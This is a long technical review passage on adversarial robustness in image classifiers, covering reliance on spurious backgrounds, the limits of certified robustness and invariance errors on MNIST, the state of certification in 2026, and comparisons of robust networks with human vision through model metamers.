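One test used ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Noise or Signal*. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and includes versions with the objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in the Mixed-Same version, and from a picture of a random class in Mixed-Rand. Pasting leaves the same rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background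 gap, measures how much a network depends on a matching background. Standard ImageNet networks had gaps of 6 to 14 percentage points.

Nine of the ten l2-trained networks had larger gaps than the standard network with the same architecture, compared with five of the ten l-infinity-trained networks. The ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

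Part of this difference may come from lower accuracy rather than from robustness to attacks. Adversarial training with that budget lowered the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%, and Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks tend to have larger background gaps. One of their standard networks, a small MobileNet with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, fell from 69.7% on Mixed-Same to 56.1% on Mixed-Rand, a relative loss of 19.5%, which is slightly more than the robust ResNet-50's. The gap also varies with architecture. An EfficientNet almost as accurate as their standard ResNet-50 had a gap of 11.9 points, compared with 6.0 for the ResNet-50.

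However, lower accuracy cannot easily explain the difference between the norms, because the l2 and l-infinity networks form pairs with similar ImageNet accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 scored 54.5%, slightly below its l2 counterpart. If the gaps came only from lower accuracy, both groups should have shown them about equally often. The contrast fits the linear model, but "nine of ten" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ten networks differ mostly in budget and share just two baselines.

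The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset by Sagawa and colleagues in which 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They then compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the standard network's for all the l2-trained networks and 60% of the l-infinity-trained ones, and it grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

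This result has two possible explanations. Robust features may represent backgrounds more strongly, or they may have lost fine details of the bird's plumage and bill, leaving the new final layer with little besides the background to use.

### Household objects and corrupted pictures

If adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, it should do the most harm on new data that break the usual correlations. Moayeri and colleagues compared two test sets. The corruptions in ImageNet-C damage the object and background together, so a blurred cow still stands on blurred grass. ObjectNet breaks the usual correlations, because people photographed household objects in their own homes from unusual angles and in unusual places.

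Adversarially trained networks kept roughly the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as standard networks did on ImageNet-C, but a smaller share on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks lose robustness to distribution shifts specifically when those shifts break spurious correlations.

The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. Moayeri and colleagues left the weather corruptions out of their ImageNet-C average, and adversarially trained networks do especially badly on one of these, fog. ObjectNet changes the angle of objects as well as their backgrounds, so a network that ignores backgrounds could still misclassify a chair lying on its side. Comparing the shares of accuracy that models retain under distribution shift can also mislead, because less accurate models tend to retain a smaller share even without adversarial training. Effective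 robustness would correct for this, but Moayeri and colleagues did not calculate it.

Noise tests on separate image regions also showed a difference between norms. On RIVAL10, sensitivity to the object relative to the background fell after both l2 and l-infinity training. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the important image regions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it fell consistently only after l2 training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M because many of its classes have similar backgrounds, so a small perturbation could make one background resemble another. This explanation would fit the linear model, but they did not measure the features' scale.

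### Bird feeders without birds

Pasted pictures can look unnatural, so *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. It collected 75 of these photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The spurious features include the feeder in pictures of hummingbirds and the flag in pictures of flagpoles.

The test measures how well a classifier's confidence in "hummingbird" separates real hummingbirds from empty feeders. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random picture of the object gets a higher confidence than a random picture of the spurious feature alone. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the classes, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.851, and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651. One of the adversarially trained networks scored 0.279 on flagpoles, so its confidence in "flagpole"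 was usually higher for a picture of a flag without a pole than for a picture of a flagpole.

The comparison is biased against robust networks. The researchers used one robust network's features to find the photographs, and they included a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers, one of which was that network, made the mistake. The other robust network had no part in the selection and did almost as badly, but it may have learned similar features. ImageNet accuracy again differs greatly, about 57% against 81%. A standard ResNet-101 with 82.8% accuracy scored 0.748, so accuracy does not determine the result, but no standard network in the comparison scored as low as the two robust ones.

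### A colour cue that improves robustness

If spurious features help a model withstand attacks, adding one to the data should raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting the pictures in CIFAR-10. In the strongest version, 95% of the pictures from the first five classes were tinted red and 95% of those from the other five were tinted green, while the remaining 5% of each group had the other colour. In the weakest version, the tint was unrelated to the class. They trained ResNet-18s on the tinted pictures without adversarial training, then attacked them on test pictures tinted the same way.

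The networks with the more reliable cue were more accurate, and their advantage was up to four times larger under attack. Lightening or darkening the pictures instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

The cue helped because it was large. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, or about 64 steps out of 255. An attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of that. The tint is therefore a spurious feature that is robust under the threat model, as a meadow's greenness is for a cow detector. Ilyas and colleagues traced many adversarial examples to non-robust features, and this experiment does not contradict them because it concerns a robust one.

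Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned and tested networks on Mixed-Same images, where the background comes from another image of the same class, and on Mixed-Rand images, where it comes from an image of a random class. Accuracy was higher with Mixed-Same images, and in nearly all cases the difference was larger under attack. A developer who compares two classifiers by robust accuracy on ordinary test data could therefore prefer the one that relies more on backgrounds.

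### When l-infinity perturbations reduce reliance

Some l-infinity-trained networks had smaller background gaps than networks with standard training, which the linear regression model cannot explain. In that model, standard training already gives spurious features zero weight, so adversarial training can only leave that weight unchanged or increase it. Real classifiers rely somewhat on backgrounds after standard training, and adversarial training might reduce that reliance.

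In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a model that allows for this. A classifier must tell two classes apart using one intended and one spurious feature, both noisy. The intended feature always points to the right class on average, while the spurious feature does so for a share ζ of the training examples and points to the wrong class for the rest. Because the intended feature is noisy, the most accurate classifier on the training data uses both. Each feature has a separability, m₁ for the intended feature and m₂ for the spurious one, which measures how far apart it places the classes relative to its spread.

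Ordinary adversarial training computes new attacks at every step, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang, Pan and Wang therefore used a two-stage version. They found the best linear classifier for clean data, attacked the data once using that classifier, and found the best classifier for the attacked data. They then compared the two classifiers on balanced data, in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the class.

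With an l-infinity budget of 0.01, the perturbations improved accuracy on balanced data across a broad range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, they improved accuracy if the intended feature was easier to separate (m₁ > m₂) and lowered it if the spurious feature was easier (m₂ > m₁). The l2 perturbations produced no consistent improvement.

In this model, adversarial training has two opposing effects on the weight of the spurious feature. An l-infinity attack moves both features by the same amount, which is a larger loss for the feature that contributes less to the decision. If that is the spurious feature, because it is unreliable or hard to separate, this effect reduces its weight. But an attack also pushes examples towards the decision boundary, so examples on which the spurious feature is right make up a larger share of those near the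 boundary, which raises its weight. An l2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so the first effect largely disappears and the second remains.

The table below shows three cases of the model, with the features' standard deviation set to 1. The l-infinity budget is 0.1, ten times the paper's, to make the changes easier to see, and the l2 budget is scaled to match at 0.14. The last three columns give the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the intended one.

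| Case | Share ζ | Trained on clean data | After l-infinity attack | After l2 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally separable (m₁ = m₂ = 1) | 70% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Intended feature easier (m₁ = 4, m₂ = 1) | 95% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Spurious feature easier (m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4) | 95% | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

The harm in the third case is much larger than the benefit in the first two. The l-infinity attack in that case lowers accuracy on balanced data from about 63% to 58%.

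Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern by training linear classifiers on synthetic data, including some trained with attacks recomputed at every step. They did not test images, where separability is hard to measure. Their result could explain why l-infinity training increased the background gap in only half of the networks on ImageNet-9, but nobody has checked whether the backgrounds there are harder to separate than the objects. To predict the effect on a real classifier, a developer would need to know the norm and budget, how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, and how its scale and separability compare with those of the intended feature.

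### Training against backgrounds directly

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* presents adversarial training as promising but acknowledges that the usual perturbations cannot distinguish intended from spurious features. One remedy is to compute a single perturbation for all the pictures from the same source instead of one for each picture, as Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) did in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Animals photographed on grass differ in shape and position but have similar backgrounds, so a shared perturbation should mostly disturb the background.

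A network trained on Mixed-Same pictures with shared perturbations scored 72.6% on Mixed-Rand, compared with 71.9% for standard training. This 0.7-point gain is too small to show much.

Changing the training pictures had a far larger effect. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the class. It scored 17.3 percentage points higher on new Mixed-Rand pictures than a network trained on the original photographs, and its background gap almost vanished. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs because it had not learned to use the background, which usually helps identify the class.

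## A certified digit classifier and what its certificate says

A certificate rules out every successful attack within a stated set of changes, including untried ones. One classifier of handwritten digits had an unusually strong certificate, yet a person with an image editor could find errors within the certified bound. These errors cast doubt on the inference that a network has learned to respond to something substantial in the picture if it provably ignores small disturbances.

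### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate concerns one model f, one input x, one set S of changes and one output y. It is a proof that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S.

The proof no longer applies if the model, the input x, the set S or the output y changes. Another round of training produces a new model, another photograph is a new input, and a rotation usually lies outside S. The output y is whatever the model returns for x, even if it is wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof covers all of S. This score uses the true label of the original image x, but not that of the altered image x + δ.

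### The radius of a linear classifier

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this shift is never larger than ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, the length of the weight vector times the length of the change. Reversing the sign takes a shift of at least |s(x)|, so no change shorter than

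r = |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂

can alter the answer. The radius cannot be any larger, because the change −s(x)·w/‖w‖₂² has length exactly r and brings the score to zero. For l-infinity changes, the divisor is the l1 norm of the weights instead. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the worst l-infinity change matches the sign of every coordinate to the model's gradient, so many tiny shifts add up.

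Suppose two numbers describe each picture, one for how cow-like the shape is and one for how green the background is. A cow on grass is (2, 2) and a camel on sand is (−2, −2). A shape classifier has weights (1, 0), a background classifier has weights (0, 1), and both answer "cow" when the score is positive. On both pictures, each classifier has a score of magnitude 2 and a weight vector of length 1, so its certified radius is 2. Someone who saw only the certificates and the accuracy on these pictures could not tell the classifiers apart.

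A cow on sand is the point (2, −2). The shape classifier labels it a cow and the background classifier labels it a camel, both with a radius of 2.

### Certificates for neural networks

Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through a network, layer by layer. For example, if a small network has inputs of 0.6 and 0.2 and the l-infinity budget is 0.05, the first input can range from 0.55 to 0.65 and the second from 0.15 to 0.25. One hidden unit computes their difference, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and another computes their sum, which lies between 0.7 and 0.9. If the score is the total of the two units minus 0.9, it lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is always positive and the class cannot change.

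With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation gives a range from −0.1 to 0.7, which doesn't prove the classifier safe. It is safe, though, because the difference plus the sum is twice the first input, so the score never falls below 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1. The calculated lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest difference, which needs a second input of 0.3, with the lowest sum, which needs a second input of 0.1. Developers reduce this slack by training networks to keep the ranges narrow. Tighter methods use linear bounds instead of plain ranges, or split a problem into cases and bound each one separately.

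Another approach limits how fast the score can change. If K is the most the score can change per unit of l2 distance, the certified radius is |s(x)|/K. For a linear classifier, K is the length of w. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid K for a deep network, but this K is often so large that the radius is tiny. They therefore build their networks from operations that never increase distances, which keeps K at 1.

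The voting method of Cohen and colleagues, called randomised smoothing, uses noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets at least a share p₁ of the votes and every other class at most p₂, the certified l2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function that also links noise to adversarial error. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Because the shares come from a finite sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds only at a chosen level of confidence. For a linear classifier with two classes and exact shares, the formula reduces to |s(x)|/‖w‖₂, so the shape and background classifiers would again get equal radii.

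### Digits that change inside the bound

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined an MNIST classifier that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2019. Its certificate guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on the test set under l-infinity changes of up to 0.4, with black at 0 and white at 1. By comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and raise the black background beside it to 0.4, which leaves little contrast.

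The proof showed that, for most test images, no change within the budget would alter the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within that budget that would alter the digit itself. Their algorithm took a test image, such as a 1, and slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits, such as 4s and 7s, to find the closest match. It then changed the pixels of the 1 to resemble that match as much as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also redrew 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the budget.

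Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Attack | Share of images on which people agreed on a new digit |
| --- | --- |
| Automated, about 25 pixels changed by any amount | 55% |
| Automated, l-infinity budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, l-infinity budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, l-infinity budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, l-infinity budget 0.4 | 88% |

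On the 100 automated images with a budget of 0.4, the certified classifier returned the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60% and its results section 63%). On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. Most of the agreement probably came from failed attacks, since people still gave the original label to about 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones.

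The proof is correct, and the classifier's output does stay constant within the budget of 0.4, but that output is often wrong for the altered digit. The 12% shows that the certified region around a digit can easily include other digits. It doesn't estimate the classifier's accuracy in ordinary use, because the researcher redrew the test digits in order to change them.

### Invariance errors and sensitivity errors

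These mistakes are invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues define them with a labelling oracle O, which returns the label people would give an image, or "none" if the image shows no recognisable class. An altered image x* within the budget is an invariance error if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) is a different class from O(x). In a sensitivity error, the output changes although the true label stays the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already described the two as complementary.

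Standard scores mostly miss invariance errors because they compare the output with the label of the original image. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this measure from one that uses the true class of the altered input. It uses the original label for convenience, since the true class of an altered input is usually unknown. In an attack on CIFAR-10, for example, nobody relabels the thousands of altered images.

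*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a precursor to the 2020 paper, describes an extreme case. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity errors and an unlimited certified radius, but it makes an invariance error whenever the true class changes. Its low accuracy would reveal the problem, so Jacobsen and colleagues also built a classifier that had almost perfect accuracy but ignored ten of its 500 input coordinates. It distinguished points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3.

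An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, without changing the classifier's answer. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere and shift some of its length into the ignored coordinates while keeping it on that sphere, which makes the classifier wrongly answer "inner". The same fault causes an invariance error in the first case and a sensitivity error in the second, so a test for only one kind of error would miss the other.

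### Does robust training cause invariance errors?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that making a model less sensitive to changes that are small in a given norm makes it more prone to invariance errors, in which the model keeps its label even though the correct label has changed. On the automatically generated images that people labeled differently from the originals, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time at a budget of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3 agreed with them 0% of the time at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4.

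The comparison at 0.3 uses only about twenty images, and its result depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues used a different undefended network, which also scored 0%. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained networks with the same architecture at a range of budgets and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose.

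In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) confirmed the effect with another controlled comparison. They tested one small network on 100 hand-made images released with the 2020 paper, before and after adversarial training. The training raised the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people on the hand-made images from 80.0% to 57.9%.

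### Why no radius is right

The conflict arises because a norm does not measure how much a picture's content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which an l2 change of size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. An l2 certificate with a radius below 19 does not cover the noise, so the model may still be too sensitive to it. A certificate with a radius above 19 covers the noise but also the pineapple, which the model must then label "goldfinch". A classifier could label both pictures correctly, but then no l2 certificate could cover the noise.

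Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the distance measure with one aligned with the oracle is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class.

An aligned distance yields a perfect classifier, which stores one example of each class and gives any new input the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

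The lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but a limited threat model can still be useful. Alignment is demanding because it must hold between all members of a class, however different they look. A developer may need only a set of changes that are certain to preserve the label, such as one-pixel shifts, even if the set omits many other harmless changes.

A later paper, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), fits the lemma. It defines a measure of threat under which, at a fixed threshold, the true labelling is robust everywhere and any classifier that is not robust everywhere must misclassify some input. This removes the conflict between robustness and correctness. But the measure's definition uses the true class of every input, which is what the classifier was supposed to learn.

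### Features that are too robust

A network trained to withstand such large changes still does well on ordinary test digits because MNIST test images with different labels rarely lie within its budget of each other, even when that budget is large enough to turn one digit into another. The digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, which leaves wide gaps between the classes. Those gaps contain altered digits that people can read but that the dataset never includes.

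Tramèr and colleagues propose that the data contain overly robust features for the network to learn. These features predict the label in the dataset and withstand changes large enough to alter the true label. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this count is fairly predictive of the digit 8, and changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects it because most pixels start near 0 or 1. In handwriting generally, it should be only weakly predictive of an 8.

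They also give a mathematical example, slightly simplified here. The true class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An intended feature x₁ equals z/2, so its sign always gives the class. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and matches z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2. In the wider world k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, which can strengthen this correlation. If k falls to 1.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

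A classifier that uses only x₂ is then about 95% accurate, and no l-infinity change up to 0.99 can alter its output. A change slightly larger than 0.5 reverses x₁ and therefore the true class. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.99 can thus make this classifier wrong on every input while its certified accuracy stays at about 95%.

This reverses the usual argument for adversarial training. At a budget below 0.5, the attacker can reverse neither feature, and the intended one is more accurate. Above 0.5, the attacker can reverse the intended feature but not the spurious one, so training for robust accuracy favours the spurious one. x₁ would then be a non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though it is the only feature that determines the class.

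### Smaller budgets, other images and data augmentation

One could object that a budget of 0.4 was too large, and Tramèr and colleagues agree that researchers should choose bounds more carefully. If no change within the budget can alter the true label, the certified set cannot contain an invariance error. But a budget of 0.3 was still too large, since editing by hand changed the true label of 26% of the digits. Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so one radius may not suit a whole dataset.

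Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the altered digits, which had changed by 0.3 or more. These changes were larger than the networks were trained to withstand, so the errors do not contradict a claim of robustness at 0.1. But they suggest that training a network to ignore small changes can make it ignore larger, more meaningful ones.

Another objection is that digits are a special case. Tramèr and colleagues concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but they chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. They expected the conflict to appear elsewhere as networks improved. They cite earlier studies in which l-infinity noise of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. Both are well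 above the limits commonly used.

Four years later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found signs of the problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The team's best network classified 73.71% of 10,000 attacked test images correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 images it got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the attacked image no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same answer, which differed from the original class.

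The network changed its answer along with the people on those pictures, so the mistakes the benchmark counted there are not invariance errors. But a network with a perfect score would have to keep the original label on about 280 pictures that now look like something else to most people. Digits therefore look like an extreme case rather than an exception. The number is uncertain because only three people took part, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny and sometimes unclear even before an attack.

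Data augmentation partly helps. If designers know that small rotations and shifts don't change which digit an image shows, they can include rotated and shifted images in training, which makes it harder for a network to rely on quirks of neatly centred images. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the altered digits. With large budgets, however, these networks still did worse than an undefended network.

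Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct approach, training on 500 altered digits that ten people had relabelled.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy under l-infinity attack at 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
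| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gave the best balance, though it didn't match the best single result on either kind of error. The human labels were essential: when Rauter and colleagues instead used the labels that the generating algorithm assigned, the standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. This would be expected from the lemma, since the missing information is where one class ends and another begins, and here it had to come from people.

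### How researchers present certificates

In the digit experiment, true labels change inside the certified set. In *Position*, which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise a problem that exists even when the true label stays the same. They point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different output, and that the starting point may itself be an adversarial example. Researchers often describe the radius instead as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

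An attacker who moves the cow picture's shape score from 2 to −1 makes the linear shape classifier answer "camel", and the altered picture has a certified radius of 1. Someone who receives only the altered picture sees a certified answer and cannot tell that it is wrong. This problem is easy to miss on test sets because their labels are known. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the radii can use them to guide a search, and they recommend showing the radii only to trusted users.

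People can also misjudge which attacks a certificate covers. On an ImageNet photograph, for example, an l2 certificate of 0.5 does not cover many of the changes that an l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows. Cullen and colleagues observe that a radius means little unless the reader knows how far apart the classes are. A radius of 0.4 on MNIST sounds less reassuring to someone who has seen the digits within that radius.

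In response to the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none, they accept that a certificate can improve security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. The paper offers no study of how users react to support this prediction, but its logical point doesn't depend on it. If an attacker is limited to the certified set, the output will not change, which is more than any test with known attacks can establish. The certificate doesn't show that the original output was right.

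### Certification in 2026

Certified accuracy is now high on digits but still modest on photographs. The table includes figures from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) on an annual contest for verification software.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Source |
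| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10, l2 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, l2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

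At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 40% is far below the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured under attack. The two figures come from different networks, and slack in the proofs accounts for only part of the gap. Training a network so that proofs are possible also lowers its ordinary accuracy, which is only 55% for the certified network.

Randomised smoothing reaches larger l2 radii on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, although these guarantees are statistical. Hu and colleagues' certificates are deterministic, and accuracy kept improving as they enlarged their networks to two billion parameters.

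Computation is another limit. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six certifiably trained networks with the verifier that won the 2026 contest. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and on 14% of the images for one network. The proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an answer very close to the decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Verifiers can also have bugs, and some of the contest's tests contain known counterexamples to catch false proofs.

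Researchers have begun to certify sets other than norm balls. One task in the contest covers small camera movements, though the ranges are around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another covers slanted digits that a trained generator produces, so its guarantee extends only to distortions the generator can make.

Certification of language models is less developed. The contest's language task concerns questions to a chatbot, such as whether it is human, and requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The task's organisers generate variants of each sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and draw the smallest box that contains all the variants' lists. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover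 the language model, and a paraphrase that the organisers did not generate may fall outside the box.

Other methods apply smoothing to the text itself. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against synonym substitution, and reports tighter bounds with less computation than earlier methods, some of which deleted words. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers certification against random changes to a prompt, a weaker guarantee than one against the worst possible change. All of these guarantees concern whether an output stays stable when the wording changes, not how an AI system conducts itself.

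Invariance errors can also occur in text, where adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Tramèr and colleagues mention a study by Kaushik and colleagues in which people changed the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. A model certified against every edit of that size would have to give its original answer even when the edit had changed the document's meaning.

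## Robust image classifiers compared with human judgement

The certified digit classifier kept its original answers when pictures were changed so that people read them as different digits. In other experiments, however, robust networks have responded to images in a more human-like way than standard networks. This similarity matters for the second step of the inference, from robustness to intended features, because designers usually want an image classifier to recognise a panda by the features a person would use.

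### Images with the same internal response

In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as another image does. To make one for a photograph x, they started from random noise x′ and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

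‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f gives the activations at a chosen stage of the network. Later stages receive nothing except the output of this one, so they also respond in the same way, and the network gives both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

Feather and colleagues first tested ten networks without adversarial training. People recognised metamers from the early stages, which still looked much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

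People recognised the metamers of each of five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those of a standard network with the same architecture. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, and smoothing a standard network's metamers helped less. Adversarial training also made the metamers of speech-recognition networks easier to understand in most comparisons. People still recognised late-stage metamers less often than natural images, even though choosing from only 16 options made the task easier.

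The improvement is informative because adversarial training is not directly designed to produce it. The training targets adversarial examples, which look unchanged to people but get a different answer from the network. A network could become immune to these and still have many unrecognisable metamers, which look completely different to people but get the same answer from the network, much like invariance errors.

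Feather and colleagues also presented each network's metamers to other networks. The other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that many of a standard network's invariances are specific to that network. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these.

### More robust does not mean more recognisable

Across 26 vision networks, robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable a network's metamers were to people, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Something in adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognisable, but a network's robustness is a poor guide to how much the training helps.

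Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust without adversarial training. One filtered its signals to avoid the distortions caused by shrinking an image. The other, VOneAlexNet, began with a block modelled on the first stage of the visual cortex. The filtered model's metamers were much more recognisable to people than VOneAlexNet's.

This example may be weaker than it looks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel had to drop seven networks with the same kind of block from their study because the networks altered or hid the gradients that attacks follow. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of such networks. If so, the two versions of AlexNet may not have been equally robust.

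A recognisable metamer also doesn't show which features a network uses to classify an image. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass their test perfectly. A network that recorded both a cow and its meadow in detail would also produce recognisable metamers, even if it then used the meadow to classify the image. The test can still show that a network has discarded information people need to recognise an object.

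It is also not always clear which part of human vision a robust network resembles. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, made images that matched photographs in the second-to-last layer of a standard or a robust ResNet-50. They flashed these images for a tenth of a second at various distances from the point where 12 participants were looking. Participants could tell the standard network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every distance. With the robust network's images, their performance fell towards chance as the images were shown further into peripheral vision.

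Images from an established model of peripheral vision, which summarises the texture in each region, gave a similar pattern of results. Harrington and Deza note that such models do not explain how people recognise an object they look at directly. The robust network may therefore resemble human vision in a way that matters little for recognising a panda seen directly.

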